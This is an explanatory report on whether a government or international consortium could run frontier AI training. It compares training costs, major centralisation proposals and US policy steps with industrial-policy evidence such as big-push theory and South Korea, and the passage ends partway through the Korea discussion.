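# Whether Governments or Consortia Could Run Frontier AI Training: What Industrial Policy Experience Shows

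## What central control of AI training means

Central control of AI training means that one organisation does all or nearly all of the training of the most capable AI systems in a country or group of countries. One state, several states together, or a consortium could run this centralised project. A consortium is a body that several companies or governments jointly own and govern while otherwise remaining separate. At present, competing private companies train these systems. Stricter versions of central control add exclusivity, a rule that such training may take place only inside the project.

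### What a training run consumes

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. The training program feeds the model text, images or code, compares its output with the desired result, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the numbers to make successful behavior more likely. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing ones.

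Developers measure the size of a run in compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert this count into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu put utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, at 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training. They assume that one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second needs roughly 110 million chip-hours and costs about $220 million. A hundred thousand chips would finish it in six to seven weeks.

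That price covers only the last step, the final training run. Before it, a company runs experiments at several scales to test which ideas work, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of this went on the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 per cent. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates are very uncertain, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three. A government that took over only final runs would leave most of the work outside its project. A competitor that learns from the leaders what works could, in principle, skip much of the experimentation and catch up for less money, though Denain and Wu find the evidence for this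 inconclusive.

Training AI models takes researchers as well as the more visible inputs, chips and electricity. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) includes researchers' pay, along with hardware and energy, in the full cost of developing a model. Companies compete hard for the best researchers. When Meta decided to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development and produces most of the public cost estimates.

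### What it costs now, and why so few can do it

A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, drawn from Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive single training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates count only the wear on each run's chips and the energy it uses. Epoch used the same method in an earlier study of 45 frontier models and found that costs were growing 2.4 times a year. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubles the estimates, so any single figure is approximate.

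Whole companies spend far more. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least two-thirds of this went to training, research and internal use. In the third quarter alone Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

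A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI has also published a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. Few countries could host many such sites. An AI industry that drew 30 gigawatts would use about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. China and the United States have more room.

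Epoch's tentative estimates for the end of 2025 show roughly who has the machines. They are measured in H100s, data-centre chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

| Developer | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | mostly rents from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | mostly rents from cloud companies |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | mostly its own sites |
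| Google | about 5 million in the whole company, perhaps under half for its AI laboratory | mostly owns |
| Meta | about 2.3 million in the whole company, perhaps half for its AI laboratory | mostly owns |

A newcomer would need capital on a scale that few investors supply. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its share sale. A newcomer would also need to secure computing capacity early. Anthropic links its present results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware puts its contracts for future chips at roughly $800 billion in total. Several of the largest contracts allow Anthropic to leave only if the supplier defaults. The suppliers are not neutral, since Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times'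 *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains.

### Neighbouring policies

Governments already intervene in AI in ways that leave training decisions to companies. Some rules apply to finished models. For instance, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes producers of software, including AI, liable for harm without proof of fault. Rules can also cover training. A US executive order in force until January 2025 required companies to notify the government of planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to disclose certain safety tests, but the companies still chose what to train and when.

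Public shareholding gives a state a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. Public computing gives researchers and smaller firms access to chips that the state has paid for, as India's national AI programme and the European Union's "AI factories" do. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies and the allocation of compute as early forms of nationalisation, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. That is a fair account of political direction, but the definition is too wide for the present question, because a government that owns 5 per cent of a company, or a cluster for its universities, cannot order anyone to start or stop a frontier training run. Kalash wants public stakes to be passive, with limited votes, because a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator has reason to regulate the firm leniently.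 The conflict of interest is greater in a centralised project, where the state may also be the developer.

Any move to central control would start from mostly private ownership. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that companies rather than governments owned most of the capacity in Epoch's study of 500 AI supercomputers.

### Why industrial policy is the comparison

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what an economy produces, through subsidy, credit, protection, procurement or direction of firms. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), the main recent review of the evidence, stresses that a government promoting one activity is also choosing, usually without saying so, not to promote another. Coordinated investment is narrower. Several firms invest, and a government or an agreement among them sets the timing, size or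 division of what they build, often because no firm would gain by going first.

China's shipbuilding drive combined the two. The national plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and the government subsidised production, investment and the entry of new yards. In 2009 it turned from encouraging entry to consolidating the industry, and from 2013 it periodically decided which firms met the standard for priority support. Juhász and colleagues cite research that found the production and investment subsidies relatively effective and the entry subsidies inefficient.

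Like frontier AI, ships, steel, aircraft and semiconductors are expensive to produce and made by a few dominant firms, and governments think their security depends on them. States have therefore tried many times to direct these industries, at great expense. The US space agency NASA received 0.7 per cent of national income in the mid-1960s, at the height of the Apollo programme to land people on the moon. OpenAI, a leading AI developer, plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about 0.15 per cent of US national income. That is a much smaller share than the US has already spent on a single goal.

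Industrial policy is an imperfect comparison for an exclusive project. As the review defines it, industrial policy works by giving private firms incentives, whereas an exclusive project would forbid them to train frontier models. Most of the policies the review covers also aimed to produce more, sooner, so they offer less guidance to a government that wants the power to hold an industry back.

### Five tests of a workable project

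"Workable" is a separate matter from "desirable". A project could pass all five of these tests and still be a bad idea.

1. The project can be set up. Some government, group of governments or consortium must obtain the legal powers, money, chips and staff, most of which now sit with companies under long contracts.
2. It can keep others from training outside it. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a state that absorbed all five would still leave a great many chips in other hands.
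3. It stays at the frontier. The comparison is with developers beyond its reach, in other countries above all. Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If foreign rivals kept up such a pace, a budget that merely matched theirs at the start and then stayed flat would be nine to sixteen times too small after two years.
4. It can slow or stop when there is reason to. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes risk thresholds beyond which work must halt, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and checkpoints where the developers must make a positive case for safety before they go on.
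5. It remains accountable. Somebody outside the project's management must be able to find out what it is doing and overrule it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts to which Congress gives binding authority over new training runs, together with internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks.

These tests conflict with one another. A project that exists to beat a foreign rival will be hard to stop, so Hastings-Woodhouse asks the project's leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race. Exclusivity also removes domestic competitors, and without them outsiders lose the easiest way of noticing that the project has fallen behind.

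### The trouble with famous cases

Juhász and colleagues observe that supporters and opponents of industrial policy have long argued from their favourite examples. Both sides have precedents to cite, since the US Department of Energy guaranteed a loan to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed, and a similar loan to Tesla, which became a very large company. Successes are also easier to remember than the programmes that copied them and failed. Even a true success lacks a comparison group, because nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the policy.

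The obvious remedy is to look at many industries and ask whether the ones with more support did better. Early studies did this, mostly found that they did worse, and inferred that the policies had failed. The review shows with a small model why that does not follow. Let an industry's performance be

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

where A is its potential, θ the size of the market failure that holds it back, s the subsidy (from 0 to 1), and φα(s) the cost of administering the subsidy, which rises ever more steeply as s grows. The parameter φ is larger where officials are less capable. Suppose that A is 10 and the cost is 5s². For an honest government the best subsidy then equals θ. An industry with a small market failure, θ = 0.2, gets a subsidy of 0.2 and performs at 8.2, where without help it would have managed 8.0. One with a large failure, θ = 0.6, gets 0.6 and rises from 4.0 to 5.8. The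 subsidies helped both, and helped the second far more, yet an observer who sees only subsidies and results finds the heavily supported industry doing worse. A government that overpays its political friends produces the same pattern.

Newer studies instead examine support that industries received for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a blockade or a war. Their results are more favourable to industrial policy. But the review acknowledges that this method measures the effect of subsidies assigned more or less at random, whereas governments choose their targets. The method therefore can't settle whether those choices will follow lobbying, as a sceptic might argue, or careful analysis, as a supporter might.

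Generalising from South Korea alone could be misleading. In the 1970s its military government promoted heavy and chemical industries that even the World Bank would not finance. Lane found that output and productivity rose in those industries and that the industries buying their products also gained. Juhász and colleagues judge the Korean drive to have been "almost certainly exceptionally effective". But Blonigen compared steel policies across many countries and found that, in developing countries, the export performance of industries that used steel got worse.

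A lesson from such a case applies to AI only if its transfer conditions hold, meaning the circumstances on which the past policy's result depended. For the American crash programmes in the review, the condition appears to be existing strength. Federal research spending in the Second World War shaped the geography of US invention for decades, but Gross and Sampat trace the whole long-run effect to the 5 per cent of local clusters that had been most inventive in 1930. NASA likewise sent its money to places that already specialised in space technology. A study of Soviet research towns leaves some doubt, because it also found lasting gains even though planners built some of the towns from nothing in thinly populated areas. The crisis may have mattered as much as the location, since participants in the space race made an effort that would be hard to sustain in ordinary times. The United States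 meets the condition of existing strength because it already has the leading laboratories. A government that has to build its first frontier developer does not meet it, so Apollo is a poor guide to its chances.

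## The proposals and the steps taken so far

American designs for a centralised project usually bring existing companies together under government direction. Countries without a frontier developer would have to create one, and their designs pool the money and staff of several states. Both kinds of design raise the questions of who trains the models, who pays, who owns the result, who decides, and whether anyone outside the project may train a frontier model.

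Many of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some also concern superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human. The case for extraordinary government powers depends largely on the expectation that such systems will arrive soon.

### American-led projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known version in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, mainly as a forecast. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 US officials will see superintelligence as a decisive military technology and the government will take charge of building it. He considers outright nationalisation possible but expects a looser arrangement, in which the leading laboratories agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture with the large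 cloud companies and the government. The legal basis might be a defence contract like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could protect its models from Chinese intelligence services, and that elected governments rather than chief executives should command a technology with such military power. He also thinks a single project could delay a training run for a few months if safety tests gave unclear results, whereas competing companies would fear falling behind. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea might join the project. Other countries would receive peaceful uses of the technology in return for giving up their own projects.

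The chapter says much less about organisation. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make parts of nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. His project would leave more in private hands than the nuclear weapons programme does. Companies would later sell civilian applications, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He leaves open who would own the models in the meantime, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how to make such a project competent.

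In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The few details suggest an arrangement different from the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with the government giving long contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies and giving AI high priority for defence supplies. The commission did not propose to merge the companies or to forbid any of them to train models, so its programme would speed up American AI development without bringing it under central control.

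In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out a much fuller plan for a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the Manhattan Project was too closed to copy, since the government hid its budget from Congress and even from the vice-president. He also considers a fully state-run project very unlikely, because the government would have to buy the companies, at a cost in the trillions, or seize them against strong legal and political opposition. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another popular model, but its work has little military use.

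Belfield prefers the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. One American contractor leads it, allies share the cost, and an ally's tier determines how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. His AI partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on the structure, funding, private partners and location of a pilot project. Companies will already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the partnership commits itself in advance to buying the next one.
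2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model, with risk assessments before, during and after the run. Users in the member countries get access over the internet, or licensed organisations receive the model itself.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for the next generation of chips, a new cluster and another run.
4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a set period.
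5. The partnership becomes a place where rival states can monitor and verify agreements about AI, much as they do in arms control.

This order lets governments withdraw after the pilot, before they have fully committed to the project. Exclusivity comes only in the fourth phase, through the sale of chips rather than a direct ban on training. But for the first three phases, the partnership must keep pace with the companies it later hopes to absorb. Those companies are also its partners, and unless the terms are generous, they have little reason to help the project become strong enough to replace them.

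Cost is a large part of Belfield's case for including allies. He expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 10^29 FLOP, and that its data centre would need tens of millions of chips and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought only the largest companies could afford this, and that they would be risking their survival by spending so much. Anthropic's fundraising from private investors and its chip contracts have since weakened this argument.

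Belfield also ranks his partnership against a private project and a purely national one. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse. It comes second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These ranks are his own judgements, and they do not show how large the differences are. The low rank for feasibility could outweigh the rest, because the partnership cannot improve safety if governments never set it up.

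### International projects that forbid outside training

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, published a more legally precise design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in January 2026. He describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He models it on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation founded in the 1960s to build and own a global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explained the choice in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They expect most uses of AGI to be commercial, so they think an organisation that sold a service is a better precedent than a weapons programme or a physics laboratory.

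The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries important to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project and share its profits. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, but it would own the models. Governments would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold just over half the votes.

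Much of the design protects the other members from the United States. Half of the computing capacity would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers set during training) and divide them among the founders, so that no government could leave with the finished system.

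MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A large lead would let the project go slowly at dangerous moments. He accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the extra control would be worth it. He also wants governments to start early, because he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That looks too high for a single run. Epoch found that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost about $17 billion in 2030. A trillion dollars is closer to what Aschenbrenner expects a whole computing cluster to cost.

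In the summary of Forethought's document, members agree to forbid all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in the same document allows some. Members may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. At the chip speed and prices used earlier for a 10^26 FLOP run, a run at this threshold would cost about $2.2 billion. That is well above the published estimates for the most expensive run to date, so companies could probably keep training models like today's without permission. The project could change the threshold later.

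Countries outside the project would also have reasons to obey the ban. Those that refrained from unapproved large training runs and from attacking members would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The others would lose all trade in AI-related products.

Whether the United States would accept this depends on what its leaders expect from AI. If they see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing costs. If they expect AI to advance explosively within a year or so, they may give up more to secure chips and foreign talent, and allies may be willing to make stronger threats, such as to withhold chip-making equipment. MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to create the project in the second situation, but he considers the first more likely. His doubts about the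 plan include slow bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter design in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere, though work on narrower systems could continue. The three authors leave aside whether governments would accept such a moratorium and what rules would enforce it. The proposal therefore illustrates complete exclusivity but does not help a government judge whether it is achievable.

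### A shared company for countries without a frontier developer

Outside the United States and China, the most popular precedent is Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer that European governments created because their separate national firms could not match the American ones. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Spain and Britain combine their national programmes in a "Public AI Company". On their own, these countries spend amounts such as $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a public data centre, too little to compete with the leaders. Their private companies also struggle. Le Chat, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral, had less than 4 per cent of the market in France in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market.

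Each country would nominate at least one organisation, which could be a private company such as Mistral or a public laboratory. These organisations would share computing, expertise and a brand, and would jointly carry out pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The national organisations would then adapt the common model to their own languages and cultures, own the adapted versions and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the organisations to national airlines that fly aircraft from a common manufacturer.

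Governments could support the company by buying shares, promising to use its models in public services, or giving it access to public computers and data. Member governments would favour their own firms, so Tan and colleagues want managers to decide on commercial grounds, without permanently reserving a share of the work for each country. They also want milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails to deliver.

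This proposal includes no ban on outside training, so the company could not slow other developers down. It would centralise the frontier work of the member countries, which do very little of it now, and add a competitor to the world market, which might make the race more crowded if the company succeeded.

Tan and colleagues think ten people could build a first version in three months, using existing open models and about 100,000 chip-hours at a cost of around $150,000. The 10^26 FLOP run costed earlier needs about 1,100 times as many chip-hours. The prototype could show whether laboratories in different countries work well together and whether anyone wants the product, but not whether these countries can train a frontier model, which is harder and much more expensive. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) announced that supporters were developing the idea and helping partners design the first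 steps.

Other advocates disagree about what the shared laboratory should produce. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes that it give its basic models away as a kind of public utility. That would spread the benefits widely, but it leaves open who would pay for the next model. Tan and colleagues see open-source software as a way of producing things and think the company also needs a business model.

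Researchers also disagree about how ambitious these countries can be. Tan and colleagues expect a consortium to become a global contender immediately. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also proposes that countries pool pre-training, but it would direct research towards areas where a country does not need to match its rivals' scale. It identifies an opening for especially reliable AI in high-value industries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that such countries cannot match the United States or China in every part of the industry and should not try to become self-sufficient. Given how much the leading American companies now spend, the two more modest assessments are easier to believe.

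### Central pre-training with competing products

Another variant would limit the central body's power by confining it mostly to pre-training. One project would pre-train the models and test them for catastrophic risks. It could also do the further training needed for this work, including training AI agents to assist its own researchers. The rules would forbid it to do anything else, and outsiders would watch it closely. More than five companies would then adapt its models, build products from them and sell access to the public.

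Competition among these companies should keep prices down and give customers a choice. The project itself could not sell services to the whole world or spend the profits on political influence. Western developers would also stop racing one another to do larger pre-training runs, because only one organisation could increase the computing used for pre-training, though a race with foreign countries could continue.

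The boundary between the project and the companies would be hard to maintain. The stages of training after pre-training also make models more capable. If the companies could spend as much as they liked on those stages, they might move their race there, so an effective limit would probably have to cover all the computing used to train a model. The project would also be the only supplier of something every company needed, and unless somebody regulated its prices, it could charge the companies monopoly prices. It would also keep very capable research agents for its own use, which would make its promise to do nothing else difficult to check.

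### Private firms with many owners

The main rival to these plans would leave AGI with private companies and spread their ownership around the world. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo". He does not claim great confidence in the model, but wanted to develop it as an explicit option so that people could compare it with a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation.

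In the full version, one or more AI companies sell shares on a stock exchange to individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere, including those of US rivals. The host government regulates the companies and can block a dangerous product. It also promises not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them.

Bostrom prefers this arrangement partly because company law and property rights already exist and have a long record. An international organisation might take years to negotiate, and nobody would know in advance how well it would work. Private investors could supply the money, and today's AI companies would resist the change less than they would resist a state takeover. He also expects widespread ownership to protect the companies, because rich and influential shareholders would oppose a government seizure that lost them money. Foreign governments with a stake might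 feel slightly less need to race, although he accepts that the stakes they can buy now would not persuade them to stop racing.

He also argues that private ownership could be fairer than an American state project, and he supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is calculated as

G = 1 − 2B

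where B is the area under a curve showing what share of the total the poorest part of the population owns. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they owned a national project equally and everyone else owned nothing, B would be half of 0.042, or 0.021, and G would be about 0.96. For the ownership of shares worldwide, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Private ownership comes out as somewhat less unequal.

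This comparison is about who profits, but control may be distributed quite differently. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each. If one shareholder held 0.1 per cent of all shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, that shareholder would have slightly more than half the votes. One person or government could then control a company owned by millions of people.

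Bostrom's model also allows for central control. He is neutral about whether one company or several should develop AGI. If only one did, the US government could ban unlicensed competing projects and license only the chosen company. That would be an exclusive project with private shareholders. His model differs from the others mainly in who owns the developer.

*Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* objects that the plan will not work, that it would do too little even if it did, and that it would have bad side effects. The plan may not work partly because it assumes that governments will leave the companies in private hands. Bostrom replies that the plan is temporary and should be compared with other politically realistic options. That is a reasonable answer to people who find the plan too modest, but it does less to answer the worry about nationalisation, because a government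 would be most tempted to break its promise to leave the companies private just when AI became decisive for national security.

Bostrom suggests some practical obstacles to a seizure. Companies could place data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the United States. Those data centres would run only while enough of the foreign governments kept sending approval. MacAskill's shutdown switches serve the same purpose, so both designs rely on foreign governments having a physical means of stopping the American government.

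### The designs side by side

| Design | Who trains | Who pays | Who owns the model | Who decides | Ban on outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: The Project | Merged laboratories with cloud companies | Mainly Congress | Left open | US government | Other countries agree to refrain; the leading US laboratories merge |
| US-China Commission: Manhattan-style programme | AI companies with government contracts | Congress | Left open | Left open | None |
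| Belfield: allied partnership | Governments and companies together | Governments, companies and investors | Left open; licensed organisations may hold copies | US government, after consulting allies | Possibly from phase 4, through chip sales |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract | Member governments, later other investors | The project | Member governments, by weighted vote | Above 10^27 FLOP without approval |
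| MAGIC | One international institution | Member states | Left open; members share benefits | Member states | Worldwide |
| Tan and colleagues: Airbus for AI | A shared company, then national organisations | Governments, investors and customers | National organisations own adapted versions | Company managers | None |
| Central pre-training | One project, then competing companies | Left open | Left open | Left open | Pre-training only |
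| Bostrom: open global investment | One or more private companies | Mainly private investors | The companies | Directors and shareholders, under regulation | Optional |

Many of the proposals don't say who would own the model, which would matter in a dispute. A company that owns the model and employs the researchers can threaten to leave and continue elsewhere. If the project owns the model, as MacAskill proposes, it can give the contract to another company, as long as one with the necessary skill exists.

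### What governments have done

No government is publicly known to run a frontier training project, but several train smaller models. Sweden has funded GPT-SW3, Singapore has funded SEA-LION, and Spain has funded Salamandra. The European Union supports research consortia. Tan and colleagues judge that the public laboratories have powerful computers but lack commercial skills and risk capital, and that few people use their models. If governments support private firms instead, foreign companies may buy those firms. Finnish and EU supercomputers helped the Finnish company Silo AI, which the American chipmaker AMD then bought. So some states control training, but their models are far behind the frontier.

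The United States has the frontier developers, but its government has so far used weaker measures. A US order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary review of AI models before release. By then, a company has normally finished and paid for the main training run, and it needs no permission to start the next one. The earlier order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt more directly with training by requiring companies to report large runs in advance.

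Public shareholdings could in principgive the government a say over training, but they have gone no further than talks and a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders. Their effect on training would depend more on the votes attached to the shares than on the percentage the public owned, as the special shares show. A passive stake of the kind Kalash recommends would bring in money without changing the companies' training plans. Even with a majority of the votes in one company, the government would control only that company, and its competitors could continue as before.

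On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. An auditor could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous training run. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the government cannot use it to stop a run. It covers the most important American developers and the leading chip designer, which would be useful if Congress later made the promises binding.

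Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported on 4 October in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The Force has 120 days to produce a report. The choice fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that national security officials would become closely involved, but his forecast also requires merged laboratories and money from Congress, neither of which exists. The Force could recommend either in its report. The companies still decide what to train and when, until Congress or the president acts on such a recommendation.

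## Why governments coordinate investment, and how AI differs

A project that would lose money by itself may make money if other projects go ahead at the same time. Economists have used this idea since the 1940s to argue that governments should coordinate investment. Many proposals for a centralised AI project start from nearly the opposite worry, that competing developers are already moving too fast. A government can sometimes get reluctant investors to start just by making a promise, but to hold back eager competitors it has to supervise them for as long as they compete.

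### The big push

The classical argument began as a plan for the poor farming countries between Germany, Russia and Italy, where about a quarter of the population had too little work or none. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) imagined 20,000 of these people working in a large shoe factory. They would buy about 90 per cent of the factory's output if they spent all their wages on shoes, but they would spend most of their wages on other things, so the factory would struggle to find buyers. If a million people went to work in a whole range of industries making the things that workers buy, they would be one another's customers. Investing in many industries at once became known as the "big push". Alacevich (2019) notes that economists often treat the article as the start of development economics.

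Rosenstein-Rodan wanted planners to treat all the new industry in the region as one enormous firm, which could collect benefits that separate firms cannot. For instance, a power station might earn too little to pay its investors while creating profits for a maker of electrical equipment. If one firm owned both, the equipment profits could pay for the power station. Private firms also train too few workers, because those workers may leave for a competitor, even though industry as a whole still benefits when they do.

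A game with two firms shows why the remedy need not cost much. Each firm can invest 10. If both invest, each gets back 15 and gains 5. A firm that invests alone gets back 6 and loses 4, and a firm that stays out breaks even. It is stable for both firms to invest or for neither to, because either firm would do worse by changing its choice alone. If neither invests, that is a coordination failure, since both would gain by investing together. A firm will invest only if it thinks the other is more than 4/9 (about 44 per cent) likely to invest as well.

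Suppose the government credibly promises to pay 5 to any firm that invests alone. The lone investor then gains 1 instead of losing 4, so investing is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Both invest, and the government pays nothing. Rosenstein-Rodan similarly thought that governments could guarantee his trust's finances without cost or risk to themselves if they had enough control over its board. That was optimistic, because real investments can fail even when everyone takes part.

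### When a push works

The story of the shoe factory hides a difficulty, which Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, found when they put the idea into equations. Their model economy has many sectors. In each sector, one firm can replace small workshops with a factory that costs F to build. The factory earns

profit = ay − F

where y is what people spend on its kind of product and a is the share of that spending left after running costs. People earn L from their labour and also receive the factories' profits. If a share n of the sectors build factories, income is therefore

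y = (L − nF) ÷ (1 − an)

Let L be 100, a be 0.5 and F be 60. A factory that opens alone earns 50 before its fixed cost and loses 10 after it. If every sector builds a factory, income falls to 80, each factory earns only 40 before its fixed cost, and its loss doubles to 20. The push makes things worse because owners who lose money spend less on one another's products.

A big push can work only if a factory helps the others even while it loses money. Murphy and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The factory may have to pay higher wages than farms or workshops, which its workers spend on manufactured goods. It may cost money now but bring in income later, when other factories need customers. Or it may help pay for something all the factories use, such as a railway.

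The railway is the most useful case for AI. Suppose factories cost 60 each to build today, sell their output tomorrow, and all need a railway that costs 30 per factory. A factory worker produces twice as much as a workshop worker, so if every sector builds, tomorrow's income is 200. Each factory then earns 100, which leaves 40 after building costs, enough to cover its 30 share of the railway. But a factory that opens alone loses 10 even if the railway is free. So no factory owner wants to build before the others do, and the railway's owners wait until there are factories to serve.

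Sometimes a promise is not enough, and the government has to subsidise the railway. If half the factories cost 80 instead of 60, that half can pay only 20 for the railway, while the rest can pay 40. A railway that costs 25 per factory is worth building, since the average factory gains 30. But if the railway has to charge every factory the same price, it cannot charge more than 20 without losing half its customers, and 20 does not cover the cost.

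Murphy and colleagues name power stations and training facilities as similar cases. They argue that governments are relatively well suited to supporting such projects, which are fairly standard and depend less on private entrepreneurs' local knowledge. A frontier training run is much less standard, because its developers are still finding out which methods work. The models also give little reason to worry about a shortage of local customers for AI, because the argument about local demand applies to countries with limited access to foreign markets, and companies can sell AI services worldwide over the internet. The argument about shared infrastructure, however, applies even to an economy that trades freely.

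### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1960 South Korea was poorer than many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Over the next three decades, its income per person grew by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, and Taiwan's by 6.2 per cent. Many economists credit policies that made exporting profitable. Rodrik (1995), in *Getting interventions right*, doubts this explanation, because Korean exports took off in the mid-1960s, when exporting was less profitable than in 1959 and 1960. Investment changed much more, rising in both countries from about 10 per cent of national output in the late 1950s to 30 per cent in 1980.

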